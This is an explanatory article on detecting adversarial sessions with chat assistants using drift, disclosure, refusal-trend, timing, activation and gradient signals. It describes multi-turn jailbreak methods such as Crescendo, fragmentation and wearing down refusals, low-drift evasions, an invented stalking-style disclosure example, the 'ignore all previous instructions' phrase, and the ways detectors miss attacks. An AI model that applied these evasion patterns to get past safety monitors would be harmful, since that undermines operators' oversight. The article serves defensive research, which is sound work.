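# Detecting adversarial users of conversational AI systems from session signals

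## What an adversarial session is, and why single messages do not reveal it

A conversational AI system, or chat assistant, is a program that answers typed messages with text from a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude and the help bots on company websites. Operators set rules against helping with malware, revealing private details about third parties, and letting competitors copy answers in bulk. Most users never come close to breaking these rules, but some spend whole conversations trying to get around them. Operators run detectors to find those conversations.

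A detector can work at the scale of a turn, a session, or an account. A *turn* is one user message and the assistant's reply. A *session* is one whole conversation. An *account* is the identity under which a person or program signs in, and it may hold thousands of sessions. An *adversarial session* is one in which the user tries to abuse or exploit the system or make it break its rules.

A session gives more context than a single message but is narrower than an account's whole history. Lee (2026) points out in *Inference-Layer Security* that one message that trips a safety filter could come from a curious researcher, a typo or the first probe of a jailbreak (an attempt to get a model past its safety rules), while totals over a whole account blur when an attack began. Lee argues this for a hypothetical provider with simulated users. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) at the security vendor Zscaler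 also classify whole conversations in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* because, they argue, jailbreaks spread over many turns get past checks on single messages.

### What a single-message filter does

A turn-level filter gives each turn a risk score, blocks the turn if the score crosses a threshold, and keeps no memory of the result. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) describes a widely deployed setting for such filters, a proxy program that sits between an application and the model and inspects every request. Proxies mostly match messages against known attack phrases, because calling a second language model would add 100 to 500 milliseconds per request.

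Attackers can spread a request over several messages so that none of them contains an obviously harmful phrase. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) cites Crescendo, a method in which the attacker makes harmless-looking requests and reaches the forbidden content only once the conversation has built up enough shared context. The paper also cites a collection of 537 jailbreak conversations written by people, who exploited the coherence of a dialogue in ways that automated single-prompt attacks do not reproduce.

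Corll shows that averaging a filter's scores over a conversation misses attacks in which every turn stays below the threshold, because a weighted average can never exceed its largest input. With a threshold of 0.7, a conversation in which every turn scores 0.5 still averages 0.5 after twenty turns. Corll replaces the average with a formula that raises the score when suspicious turns persist, but neither formula caught a single attack in two collections where the attackers used innocuous language throughout. If every turn scores zero, there is nothing to accumulate, so the detector has to retain what the user asked and what the assistant disclosed.

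Lowering a filter's threshold makes it flag more harmless conversations. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it flags at least one message in about 18% of harmless twenty-turn conversations, since $1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$.

### Risk that accumulates

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give the problem a formal definition under the name *conversational risk accumulation*. They write a session as a sequence of turns $S = (t_1, \dots, t_n)$, where each turn $t_i$ pairs a user input with a reply. A label $y(S)$ equals 1 if the session as a whole violates a policy and 0 otherwise. A turn-level score $g(t_i)$, between 0 and 1, depends on the current turn alone. A session shows accumulated risk when three conditions hold:

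- the session violates policy: $y(S) = 1$;
- every turn passes the turn filter: $\max_i g(t_i) < \tau$, where $\tau$ is the turn threshold;
- some score that uses the history reaches the session threshold $\theta$: $\max_i G(t_i \mid S_{1 \dots i-1}) \geq \theta$.

Which sessions meet the definition depends on the filter, because a better $g$ catches more turns on its own and leaves fewer sessions in the class. The condition on $G$ is weak by itself, since a function that gives every conversation a score of 1 satisfies it. The condition is meaningful only for a particular $G$ that also keeps harmless sessions below $\theta$, so false alarms matter as much as correct detections in this field.

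Mishra and colleagues list five ways risk can build up. A user can split a forbidden procedure into innocent questions (fragmentation), press until refusals weaken (behavioural conditioning), collect facts that are sensitive only in combination (aggregation leakage), shift the conversation's goal in small steps (intent drift), or plant misleading instructions that later replies rely on (context poisoning).

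Aggregation leakage is the easiest to show without printing anything dangerous. In an invented example, a user writes to a company's chatbot about a damaged parcel. The user asks when reception opens, then who signed for the parcel, and the chatbot names an employee, Dana Reyes. The user then asks for her job title for a letter, which building she is in, which days she could sign for a replacement, and whether there is a direct number in case the courier gets lost. Mishra and colleagues track six attributes for a person: name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact. The table shows invented scores for each turn alongside the share of these attributes the user has gathered.

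| Turn | What the caller learns | Turn score | Share of six attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing personal | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 2 | name, employer | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 3 | role | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 4 | location | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| 5 | schedule | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 6 | contact | 0.25 | 1.00 |

A turn threshold of 0.5 flags none of the turns, but a session threshold of 0.8 on the running share flags the session at turn 5, before the chatbot gives out the number. By then, a stranger already knows where a named woman works and on which days.

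But a real courier might ask the same questions. *TRACE* (2026), a procedure for evaluating whole conversations, therefore has the judge make the best case for both readings before scoring. The judge then rates from 1 to 10 how plausible it is that someone with the stated purpose would ask these questions in this order, and whether the follow-ups narrow towards risky details. Asking about Dana Reyes's building fits the parcel story, but asking about her weekly pattern and direct line fits it less well.

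Some long attacks do not depend on assembling a harmful request from separate messages. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes how attackers fragment harm across turns, but it also cites work that compressed such attacks into single prompts. Corll cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which multi-turn jailbreaks behaved much like repeated single attempts, with success rising with more attempts and then levelling off. If that holds widely, many adversarial sessions consist of repeated, visible attempts, and persistence is a better sign of them than harm hidden across messages. We don't yet know how many real attacks are of each kind, so a detector has to allow for both.

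### The kinds of adversarial user

Lee sorts malicious sessions into eight types and assigns each to the team that would handle it. The types fall into four broader groups according to what the user wants, and hostile users form a fifth group.

People who seek forbidden help want malware, an extortion script, somebody's personal data, or the use of the assistant's own tools to attack a third party. People who wear down refusals try to defeat the rule itself by reframing and resubmitting a refused request until the assistant complies. One person often does both in a single session.

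Harvesters collect a model's answers to train a rival model on them, a practice called distillation. Their individual questions can be ordinary. Lee cites a disclosure by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models, an average of under 700 per account. Lee concedes that a genuine researcher can resemble a harvester.

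Automated abusers run many fake accounts, flood a service with requests to exhaust its capacity, or use stolen access keys. The timing of their requests may reveal more than the wording, because programs send requests at more regular intervals than people do.

Lee does not include a class for hostile users who insult or threaten the assistant but may not want anything forbidden. Whether they belong in the same category as jailbreakers is partly an empirical question, and one large audit provides relevant evidence.

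### Hostility and rule-breaking

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) examined 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* This public collection contains conversations held from April to August 2023 on a demonstration site and on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models. It covers 25 models and about 1.5 million user messages, fewer than two per conversation on average.

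The researchers ran two detectors over the same messages. One was a lexicon of search patterns written to catch speech aimed at the assistant, with eight categories including profanity, insults, threats and jailbreak commands. The other was the set of OpenAI moderation classifier labels that came with the collection, from which they used harassment and hate as the closest counterpart to the lexicon. A language model then judged samples of the flagged messages, and one of the researchers re-judged 107 items blind. The researcher and the model agreed on 83% to 100% of items, depending on the task, but profanity was the only lexicon category the researcher checked.

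The lexicon flagged 31,755 user messages and the harassment labels flagged 16,484. Only 3,240 messages carried both flags, which is 7% of those with either. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when two raters always agree, was 0.12. The overlap is small because a command to ignore all previous instructions contains nothing toxic, so a toxicity classifier doesn't flag it, while a request for a racist joke is toxic but doesn't attack the assistant.

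Many flags were also wrong. The judge confirmed about 39.5% of lexicon flags, 35.0% of double flags and only 8.1% of the harassment flags that the lexicon had not matched. Applying those shares to the flag counts gives Zeng and colleagues' precision-adjusted rate of mistreatment, 0.90% of user messages, or roughly 13,500 cases. The rate counts messages, not conversations or people, and about half of the confirmed lexicon cases were coercion or solicitation, not abuse. It also misses some cases, since a human reader found four among 29 messages that neither detector had flagged.

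Coercive and hostile messages also differ in timing. Coercive messages (mostly jailbreak commands and brusque demands) made up 1.14% of opening messages, fell to 0.53% at the second message and rose again to 0.74% by the twelfth. Profanity, insults and threats started at 0.84% and reached 1.25% by the twelfth. This rise also appears when only conversations with at least twelve user messages are counted, so it does not come from calmer people leaving early. Zeng and colleagues interpret the early peak as premeditated misuse and the later rise as frustration. They also found that hostile messages followed 3.16% of assistant apologies and 1.66% of other replies, which fits that interpretation, though the association may arise because hard conversations produce both apologies and hostility.

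The jailbreak results are more reliable than the affective ones. The judge confirmed 82.4% of sampled jailbreak flags, though many of those messages repeated the same copied text. Profanity patterns produce most of the affective flags, and the judge confirmed just 11.5% of those, so some of the late rise may be swearing in stories or pasted text. Arena visitors also come to provoke models, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to an ordinary assistant. Even so, the weak overlap shows that a detector of abusive language is a poor substitute for a detector of rule-breaking, because it would miss polite attempts to break rules and stop users who swear at a wrong answer.

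### Counting flags: the 5% rule

An early attempt to label whole conversations counted flagged messages. In 2022 Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, wanted to train a successor on the resulting conversations without teaching it to imitate trolls. They called a conversation adversarial if the deployed safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. Of the 227,637 conversations, 60,128 (26%) met this definition.

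Xu and colleagues called the split "relatively arbitrary", and the adversarial share does depend on the threshold, rising to 42% at a threshold of 2% and to 47% at 1%. The split still reflected a real difference, since paid raters judged 23.0% of human messages in the adversarial group inappropriate, against 4.8% in the other.

But the rule had all the weaknesses of the classifier it was based on. On messages from the deployment, that classifier had an F1 score of 51 out of 100 for unsafe text. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flags that are right, and recall, the share of unsafe messages caught.) The test was hard, since any unsafe text in that data had already got past the same classifier, but its scores of 80 to 94 on older datasets gave little indication that it would do so badly. Conversation length also distorted the result. One flagged message was enough to make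 an eighteen-message conversation adversarial, but not a twenty-message one. The rule didn't take the order of messages into account, so a steady escalation counted the same as a bad joke at the start and another at the end. A session that met Mishra and colleagues' definition would have had no flagged messages, so the rule would have labelled it standard.

### Measuring whether a detector works

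Suppose a detector gives each session one score. Mishra and colleagues use the highest score reached at any turn. Four adversarial sessions might score 0.92, 0.81, 0.58 and 0.35, and six benign ones 0.66, 0.41, 0.30, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.08.

The *true-positive rate* is the share of adversarial sessions that raise an alarm, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of benign sessions that do. Both depend on where the operator sets the threshold.

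| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 0.33 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial session scores above a randomly chosen benign one. Four adversarial and six benign sessions make 24 pairs. The adversarial sessions at 0.92 and 0.81 each outscore all six benign ones, the session at 0.58 outscores five, and the session at 0.35 outscores four. The adversarial session therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank benign sessions above adversarial ones.

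A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm. Mishra and colleagues tested a stripped-down detector that scored every adversarial session above every benign one, for an AUROC of 1.000. But its scores were bunched so tightly near the top of the scale that every benign session also crossed the alarm threshold, giving a false-positive rate of 100%.

A detector trained on single messages may do less well on conversations. In *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026) combined a set of small classifiers trained only on single prompts. On single prompts from unfamiliar sources, the combined detector caught 66% of attacks, flagged 31% of harmless prompts and had an F1 of 0.757. On multi-turn conversations its F1 fell to 0.660, still higher than the methods they compared it with. The two tests used different data, so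 the change of format may not explain the whole drop.

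## What is measured during a session

A session detector reduces the conversation so far to a few numbers and updates them after every turn. These numbers, called *session signals*, can come from the text, the user's behaviour, or the internal state of the model that writes the replies. Mishra and colleagues define three text signals in enough detail to recompute by hand. These signals measure how far the topic has moved, how much the assistant has disclosed, and how fast its refusals are fading.

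### Topic drift

To compare topics, a program first converts text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that works like an arrow in space. A neural network produces the embeddings so that texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. Mishra and colleagues embed the user's opening intent as $\mathbf{e}_0$ and a summary of the conversation at turn $t$ as $\mathbf{e}_t$. Drift is one minus the cosine of the angle $\varphi_t$ between them, and the cosine is the dot product of the two arrows divided by the product of their lengths:

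$$S_1(t) = 1 - \cos \varphi_t$$

Drift is 0 when the two arrows point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but here is an example with two. If the opening is $(1, 0)$ and the conversation has reached $(0.6, 0.8)$, the cosine is 0.6 and the drift is 0.4.

People change the subject for many harmless reasons, and some attackers never change it. Mishra and colleagues tested drift on CRA-Bench, their collection of artificial eight-turn sessions in which every attack has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic. Drift alone had an AUROC of 0.992 on fragmented requests and 1.000 on attempts to wear down refusals. On attempts to collect facts about a person, its AUROC was 0.000, meaning every harmless session drifted further than every adversarial one. This is probably because someone collecting facts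 about one target stays on one topic.

The researchers later added two kinds of attack designed to keep drift low. In one, the user builds up a fictional persona and makes the harmful request from within it. In the other, the user buries the request among long harmless passages. Drift alone scored 0.65 and 0.79 on these attacks, respectively.

The signal also depends on a usable starting point. Many conversations open with a greeting or a vague request for help, and when a user opens with the forbidden topic, there is no earlier topic to measure drift from. Mishra and colleagues suggest measuring distance from the retrieved documents instead for company assistants that look up documents before answering, and from the learning objective for tutoring systems. They present both ideas as sketches and have not tested them.

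### Accumulated disclosure

The disclosure signal tracks what the assistant has revealed about each person, organisation or place. After every reply, a program picks out names and searches for patterns such as phone numbers, email addresses and access keys. It then records which attributes of each entity the user now knows. For a person, the attributes are the six from the parcel example.

Each attribute has a weight that depends on its sensitivity: 0.05 if it is public, 0.10 if internal, 0.20 if confidential and 0.35 if restricted. Let $w_k$ be the total weight of the facts disclosed about entity $k$, $w_k^{\max}$ the weight of all its attributes together, and $a_k$ the share of its attributes that the user knows. The signal is

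$$S_2(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, a_k^2}{\sum_k w_k^{\max}}$$

Squaring the share makes a nearly complete profile count far more than a few facts. Knowing one of six attributes gives $(1/6)^2 \approx 0.03$, and knowing five gives $(5/6)^2 \approx 0.69$. The formula then multiplies this factor by the disclosed weight, so the result depends on how sensitive the facts are as well as how many are known.

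The table applies the formula to the caller who asked about Dana Reyes, on the assumption that her name and employer are public, her role is internal, her location and contact details are confidential, and her schedule is restricted. These classifications give a maximum weight of 0.95.

| Turn | New facts | Disclosed weight | Share squared | $S_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | name, employer | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
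| 3 | role | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 4 | location | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 5 | schedule | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 6 | contact | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Mishra and colleagues set the default warning level for this signal at 0.20, so the warning would come at turn 5.

The signal can fall in longer conversations even when the caller has lost no information, because the denominator grows with every entity the assistant mentions. If the chatbot had also named ten of Reyes's colleagues and revealed nothing else about them, the signal at turn 5 would be 0.05 instead of 0.55, although the caller would know just as much about Reyes. The claim by Mishra and colleagues that the signal cannot fall as long as every turn reveals something new holds only if the list of entities is fixed from the start. They do list spreading disclosures over many entities among the unsolved evasions. Tracking the highest value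 for any one person would avoid this dilution.

The program that finds names also does not distinguish private people from famous ones. The harmless sessions in CRA-Bench discuss figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, so they contain many names and places. Mishra and colleagues attribute the reversed rankings on fact-collecting sessions to this, but their tests suggest that drift is the cause. The AUROC on these sessions was 0.000 when they removed the disclosure signal from a weighted sum of all three signals, and 0.678 when they removed drift instead.

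To limit memory use in long sessions, Mishra and colleagues suggest storing only the riskiest entities and gradually discarding old facts. But the detector can then fail to connect a person mentioned at turn 5 with the same person mentioned at turn 45.

### Refusal trend

A user who wears down an assistant should leave a run of refusals followed by a run of compliant answers. Mishra and colleagues label each reply 1 if the assistant refused or hedged and 0 if it complied. They fit a straight line to the labels in a window of recent turns, six by default, and reverse the sign of its slope:

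$$S_3(t) = -\,\text{slope}(c_{t-w}, \dots, c_t)$$

For six replies labelled 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, the turn numbers average 3.5 and the labels average 0.5. The products of each turn's distance from 3.5 and its label's distance from 0.5 sum to −4.5. The squared distances of the turn numbers sum to 17.5. The slope is therefore $-4.5 / 17.5 \approx -0.257$, and the signal is +0.257.

Mishra and colleagues define the labels inconsistently. They first code a compliant reply as 1 and a refusal as 0, then call the same variable a refusal indicator. The formula works only with refusal coded as 1. Under the other coding, it would give −0.257 for the worn-down assistant in the example, and the signal would fall as the risk rose.

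The default warning level of 0.35 does not work either. With six or more replies in the window, the raw signal can never exceed 0.257, so it would never trigger the warning. Mishra and colleagues also use a version rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, but a session with no trend scores 0.5 on that scale, so an ordinary conversation would trigger the warning. An operator would have to choose a new level for either version.

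The paper also states that the signal cannot respond until a full window of replies has passed after refusals begin to decline. The formula reacts sooner, since five refusals followed by one compliant reply already give +0.143. An early reaction can help detect an attack sooner, but a single compliant reply is weak evidence of one. If an assistant wrongly refuses a nurse's question about a safe dose and answers once she explains her job, the trend looks the same as in a successful attack.

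Because the signal measures change, it does not reflect the overall level of refusals. It is 0 both for a user whose last six requests were all refused and for a user who has never been refused. It also returns to 0 once an attacker has received a full window of compliant replies.

Its input is also crude. The reference program recognises refusals from a list of keywords, so it could miss an unusual refusal or count a compliant answer that opens with a caution as a refusal. Mishra and colleagues compared this keyword detector with Llama Guard 3, a *guard model* from Meta, which is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Over 200 turns, the two agreed 11.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.00. Because the guard model labels safety rather than refusal, this result shows that its labels cannot replace the keyword labels, but not how well the keywords identify refusals.

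### What the text signals cost

Computing all three signals on an Apple processor took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn session, 407 milliseconds at 32 turns and 1,743 milliseconds at 128. The time per turn grows because the program recalculates the signals from the beginning of the conversation at each turn. Storing earlier results could avoid most of this work, since the refusal trend depends only on the most recent labels and the disclosure record changes only when new facts appear.

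In the same benchmark, the smallest Llama Guard 3 model took 84 milliseconds to classify a complete eight-turn transcript. The signals therefore save little time per check in short sessions. Their advantage in those sessions is showing an operator which aspect of the conversation triggered the alert.

### The path of a conversation

Drift compares the current position with the starting point and ignores the route between them. If each turn has an embedding, the embeddings form a path, and a detector can measure its shape. *Path length* is the total distance covered:

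$$L_t = \sum_{i=2}^{t} \|\mathbf{e}_i - \mathbf{e}_{i-1}\|$$

*Curvature* measures how sharply the path bends. A simple version divides the angle between two consecutive steps by the average length of those steps. A conversation that keeps moving in one direction has a curvature of 0.

Two conversations drawn on a grid can both have a path length of 3 but differ in shape. One moves in a straight line through $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(3,0)$, ending 3 units from its start. The other moves through $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$, making two right-angled turns and ending 1 unit from its start. Steady escalation might look like the straight path. A user who tries a new approach after a refusal might produce the turns, but so might someone who chats about a recipe, then a holiday, then the recipe again.

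*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) used the geometry of such paths to predict attacks before the assistant produced harmful content. The first few turns were enough to predict the outcome better than chance, but the number of turns explained most of the near-perfect scores on whole conversations.

### Timing, retries and tool use

*Behavioural signals* come from the server's logs of what the user did and when, so they work even if the detector cannot interpret the text.

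Request timing is the simplest signal to measure. A detector can divide the standard deviation of the gaps between messages by their mean. Gaps of 12, 95, 41 and 300 seconds give a value of about 1.0, as one might expect from a person who reads, thinks and gets interrupted. Gaps of 30.1, 29.8, 30.2 and 29.9 seconds give about 0.005, which suggests a program. Many legitimate customers also use programs, so the operator still has to decide whether automation is a problem. An attacker's program can also avoid regular timing by waiting for random intervals.

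A *burst* is a large number of requests in a short time, which a detector can measure as the highest count in any minute. Bursts can be a sign of attempts to overload a service or copy a model's answers in bulk. They also occur when an app resends messages after a network failure, or when an office shares one access key.

A *retry* is a message that closely resembles one the assistant has just refused. A detector can find retries by comparing embeddings and count them over the session. The count helps detect attackers who resubmit the same request in new words, which Yang and colleagues found in many multi-turn jailbreaks. People also rephrase when an assistant has misunderstood them, so the count is stronger evidence of an attack when the refused request was dangerous. A count of *repeated refusals* catches cases that the refusal trend misses, since six refusals in a row give a slope of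 0 but a count of 6.

Tool use matters when the assistant is an *agent*, a model that can search databases, open files or run programs. Each action may be allowed even when the full sequence is not, as when an agent copies a customer database through hundreds of small queries. Mishra and colleagues propose treating each tool call as a turn, recording which accounts, files and fields it touches, and watching for rising privileges, a widening range of data sources, and more frequent access to sensitive records. They have not tested this on real agents, and a legitimate repair could show the same pattern when an engineer diagnoses a fault and then asks for permission to fix it. The case for looking beyond single messages is strong for agents. In *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026), classifiers that examined one agent turn at a time had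 an F1 of at most 0.26, though the data spread the attacks over several turns by design.

### Signals inside the model

An operator that runs its own model can also measure the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. The model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of several thousand of these numbers. The vector at the last token reflects the whole conversation up to that point, so the vectors from successive turns trace a path much like the path of embeddings.

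*NeuroFilter* (2026), a method for protecting private data held by agents, uses the change in activation from one turn to the next and calls it *activation velocity*:

$$\mathbf{v}_t = \frac{\mathbf{a}_{1:t} - \mathbf{a}_{1:t-1}}{\Delta t}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_{1:t}$ is the activation after the model has processed the conversation up to turn $t$. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, derives five features from the same kind of path. If $d_t$ is the distance between the activations at turns $t-1$ and $t$, the features are:

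- the latest step, $d_t$;
- the cosine similarity between the latest activation and the one before it;
- the path length so far, $C_t = d_2 + \dots + d_t$;
- the change in step size, $d_t - d_{t-1}$;
- the average step, $C_t / (t-1)$.

If the first three steps have lengths 2, 2 and 7, the path length is 11, the change in step size is 5, and the average step is about 3.7. Kulkarni hypothesizes that an attacker has to build trust, change direction and then escalate, and that each phase moves the activations. If so, attacks should produce longer paths than ordinary conversations, whatever direction the activations move.

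To test this, Kulkarni had a language model write 1,125 conversations for training and 797 for testing. Each turn had one of three labels: benign, adversarial, or "pivoting" for turns in which the user steers towards the harmful request. A classifier made of decision trees scored each turn from the activations, with or without the five features. On Google's Gemma 3 27B, adding the features raised the share of adversarial conversations detected from 76.2% to 93.8%, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%. Separate classifiers for four model families detected between 89% and 96%.

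When Kulkarni gave every turn in a conversation the same label, instead of labelling pivoting turns separately, the false-positive rate rose to between 50% and 59%. One likely reason is that the classifier learned to treat the harmless opening of an attack as adversarial. Operators rarely have labels for individual turns, so this is a serious obstacle in practice.

Results on real conversations were much worse. Kulkarni selected English conversations with at least seven user messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection that Zeng and colleagues audited. A classifier trained only on the artificial conversations flagged 99.1% of the harmless real ones. Kulkarni then added 1,200 real conversations and 300 from SafeDialBench, a collection of multi-turn attacks, to the training data. The paper's abstract reports detection rates of 47% to 71% on the real conversations, while its breakdown by model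 gives 52% to 58%, with false-positive rates of 4.9% to 6.9%.

Kulkarni's main result is 89.4% detection with 2.4% false positives, on a test set where only 166 of the 963 adversarial conversations (17%) were real chats. The false-positive rate is also hard to reconcile with the rates Kulkarni reports separately for the same model. Those are 2.0% on the 200 harmless artificial conversations and 5.4% on the 634 harmless real ones, which would average about 4.6%.

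The mixed set also contained 200 SafeDialBench conversations. The classifiers caught nearly all of them, but caught none when Kulkarni left that collection out of the training data. Every SafeDialBench conversation is adversarial, so a classifier could get the same results by learning the collection's style. The high detection rate is therefore weak evidence that the classifiers recognized the attacks themselves.

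The labels on the real conversations are weak too. A message counted as adversarial if OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged it, and Zeng and colleagues found that such flags overlap little with coercive messages. A detector could recognise every attempt to break the rules and still score badly against these labels. These results therefore show how well the detector reproduces moderation flags, and there is still no good test of the method on genuine attacks.

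Path length is also unlikely to account for most of the classifier's accuracy. On the mixed data, the five features alone caught 87% to 93% of adversarial conversations but flagged 57% to 74% of harmless ones. Adding the full activations cut false positives to between 2% and 4%. The activations contain information about the conversation's subject, so the classifier seems to need content as well as movement. Detection was worst on real conversations of more than 20 turns, at 31% to 42%. Kulkarni suggests that harmless conversations of that length also build up long paths.

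The method also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out models available only through another company's API, and reading the activations adds about 100 milliseconds per turn. A classifier built for one model does not work on another. When Kulkarni trained on the five features from one model and tested on a different one, F1 averaged about 50%. Kulkarni also simulated evasion by shrinking the movement between activations, and detection kept working until the simulation removed 80% to 90% of the movement in the adversarial turns. But the simulation altered the vectors directly, whereas an attacker has to write messages. The study did not test people who write messages to evade the detector.

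### Gradients in long dialogues

Another internal signal is the *gradient*, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make a given reply more likely. GradSafe, a detector for single prompts, computes the gradient for the compliant reply "Sure" to the user's prompt. Unsafe prompts tend to produce similar gradients in a small set of parameters, so GradSafe averages the gradients from known unsafe prompts and scores a new prompt by its cosine similarity to that average.

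In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, researchers at the University of Louisville extended GradSafe to conversations. They scored groups of consecutive user messages and used the highest group score as the conversation's score. They varied the group size to test whether more context helps. The detector used only user messages because the researchers wanted to stop an attack before the model replied.

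They tested it on the 537 human-written jailbreak conversations mentioned earlier, using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They first compared these with 183 short, harmless conversations that Google's Gemini had written about topics such as cooking and travel. With three messages per group, the AUROC was 0.98. They then replaced the Gemini conversations with 2,000 real ones, matched in length to the attacks, from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The AUROC fell to 0.76. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the Gemini conversations flagged 90.9% of those from WildChat.

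The artificial chats were cleaner and shorter than the attacks, so the drop reflects both differences. The real chats included some jailbreak templates and role-play tests, which the researchers kept in the harmless group, so some of the flags counted as false alarms may have been correct. But a few mislabelled conversations can't explain a figure as high as 90.9%, and the result matches Kulkarni's experience with artificial training data.

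The researchers repeated the test with 149 successful attacks generated by Crescendo, the gradual method described earlier, and with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the AUROC for each group size, with the real conversations as the comparison in every case.

| User messages per group | Human attacks, Llama | Crescendo attacks, Llama | Human attacks, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
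| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| all | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, scoring each message separately worked best against human attackers. The researchers attribute this to dilution, in which harmless messages pull the gradient away from the unsafe direction. Short groups of messages also did better than the full history in conversations with seven or more user messages (0.86 for pairs, 0.74 for the full history). But on Qwen the full history did best, so dilution is not a general rule. Even the best result in the table is far from a usable alarm, since scoring single messages caught 51% of the human attacks with the threshold set to flag 10% of harmless chats.

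These results don't contradict Kulkarni's use of the whole path. Kulkarni measures each step and adds up the distances, while the Louisville detector joins the messages and takes a single measurement. A short harmful passage can have little effect on the measurement of the joined text and still produce a large step along a path. The two studies also used different attacks and labels, so we can't tell from their scores which approach is better.

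Three attempts to repair the detector each lowered its AUROC. The first subtracted the effect of the surrounding context, and the second removed gradient directions common in harmless conversations. The third built a new reference from multi-turn attacks, but its test used only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations.

The Crescendo results are the most worrying, because larger groups ranked successful attacks below ordinary chats. Crescendo's messages are polite and formal, and the harmful material tends to appear in the assistant's replies, which the detector did not examine. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) offers a related explanation based on the model's activations. By the end of a Crescendo conversation, the activations for the jailbroken reply were closer to those for harmless text than to those for harmful text. A detector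 that looks for activations in a known harmful region could therefore miss the attack, although one that measures path length might still detect the movement.

An operator can also monitor the reply as the model writes it. *TrajGuard* (2026) follows the activations from token to token and intervenes when they move towards regions associated with harmful text. It had a detection rate of 95% in its own tests and took 5.2 milliseconds per token, or 2.6 seconds for a reply of 500 tokens. Those tests used different data from the Louisville study, so they do not show that the method would catch the same Crescendo attacks. The method also relies on reference examples of safe and harmful text, which an operator may have to update for specialised subjects such as medicine or law.

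## Combining signals with weights, rules and decision trees

An alarm compares a single number with a threshold, but a session produces several signals, which can conflict. Combining these signals into one risk score is called *fusion*. The simplest method is to multiply each signal by a weight and add the results.

### A weighted sum

Mishra and colleagues first put their three signals on the same scale. Drift runs from 0 to 2, so they halve it to get $\tilde{S}_1$. Disclosure, $S_2$, already lies between 0 and 1. The refusal trend can be positive or negative, so they apply the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

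$$\tilde{S}_3(t) = \sigma(\kappa \, S_3(t))$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how quickly this value approaches its limits. With the default weights, the risk score is

$$\text{CRA}(t) = 0.35\,\tilde{S}_1(t) + 0.45\,S_2(t) + 0.20\,\tilde{S}_3(t)$$

The weights add up to 1, so the score also stays between 0 and 1. The default warning level is 0.45.

Suppose a session has a raw drift of 0.60 and a disclosure score of 0.25, and the assistant has refused three times and then complied three times. That pattern of replies gave a trend of +0.257 in the earlier example, which becomes 0.78 if $\kappa$ is 5.

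| Signal | Rescaled value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.105 |
| Disclosure | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.113 |
| Refusal trend | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.156 |
| Total | | | 0.37 |

The score is below 0.45, so it triggers no warning, even though the assistant has stopped refusing and the disclosure signal has passed its own warning level of 0.20.

The logistic function also raises the scores of ordinary sessions, because it maps a flat refusal trend to 0.5, which adds 0.10 to the score. A session with a flat refusal trend therefore cannot score below 0.10. Mishra and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented harmless conversation whose signals they describe as low and stable, but its scores are between 0.06 and 0.09.

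This constant can mislead someone reviewing an alert. A weighted sum usefully shows how much each signal contributed, and Mishra and colleagues propose recording this for reviewers. In their example, an alert's score of 0.61 consists of 0.28 from drift, 0.22 from disclosure and 0.11 from declining refusals. A flat trend would have contributed 0.10, so the decline in refusals accounts for only 0.01 of the score.

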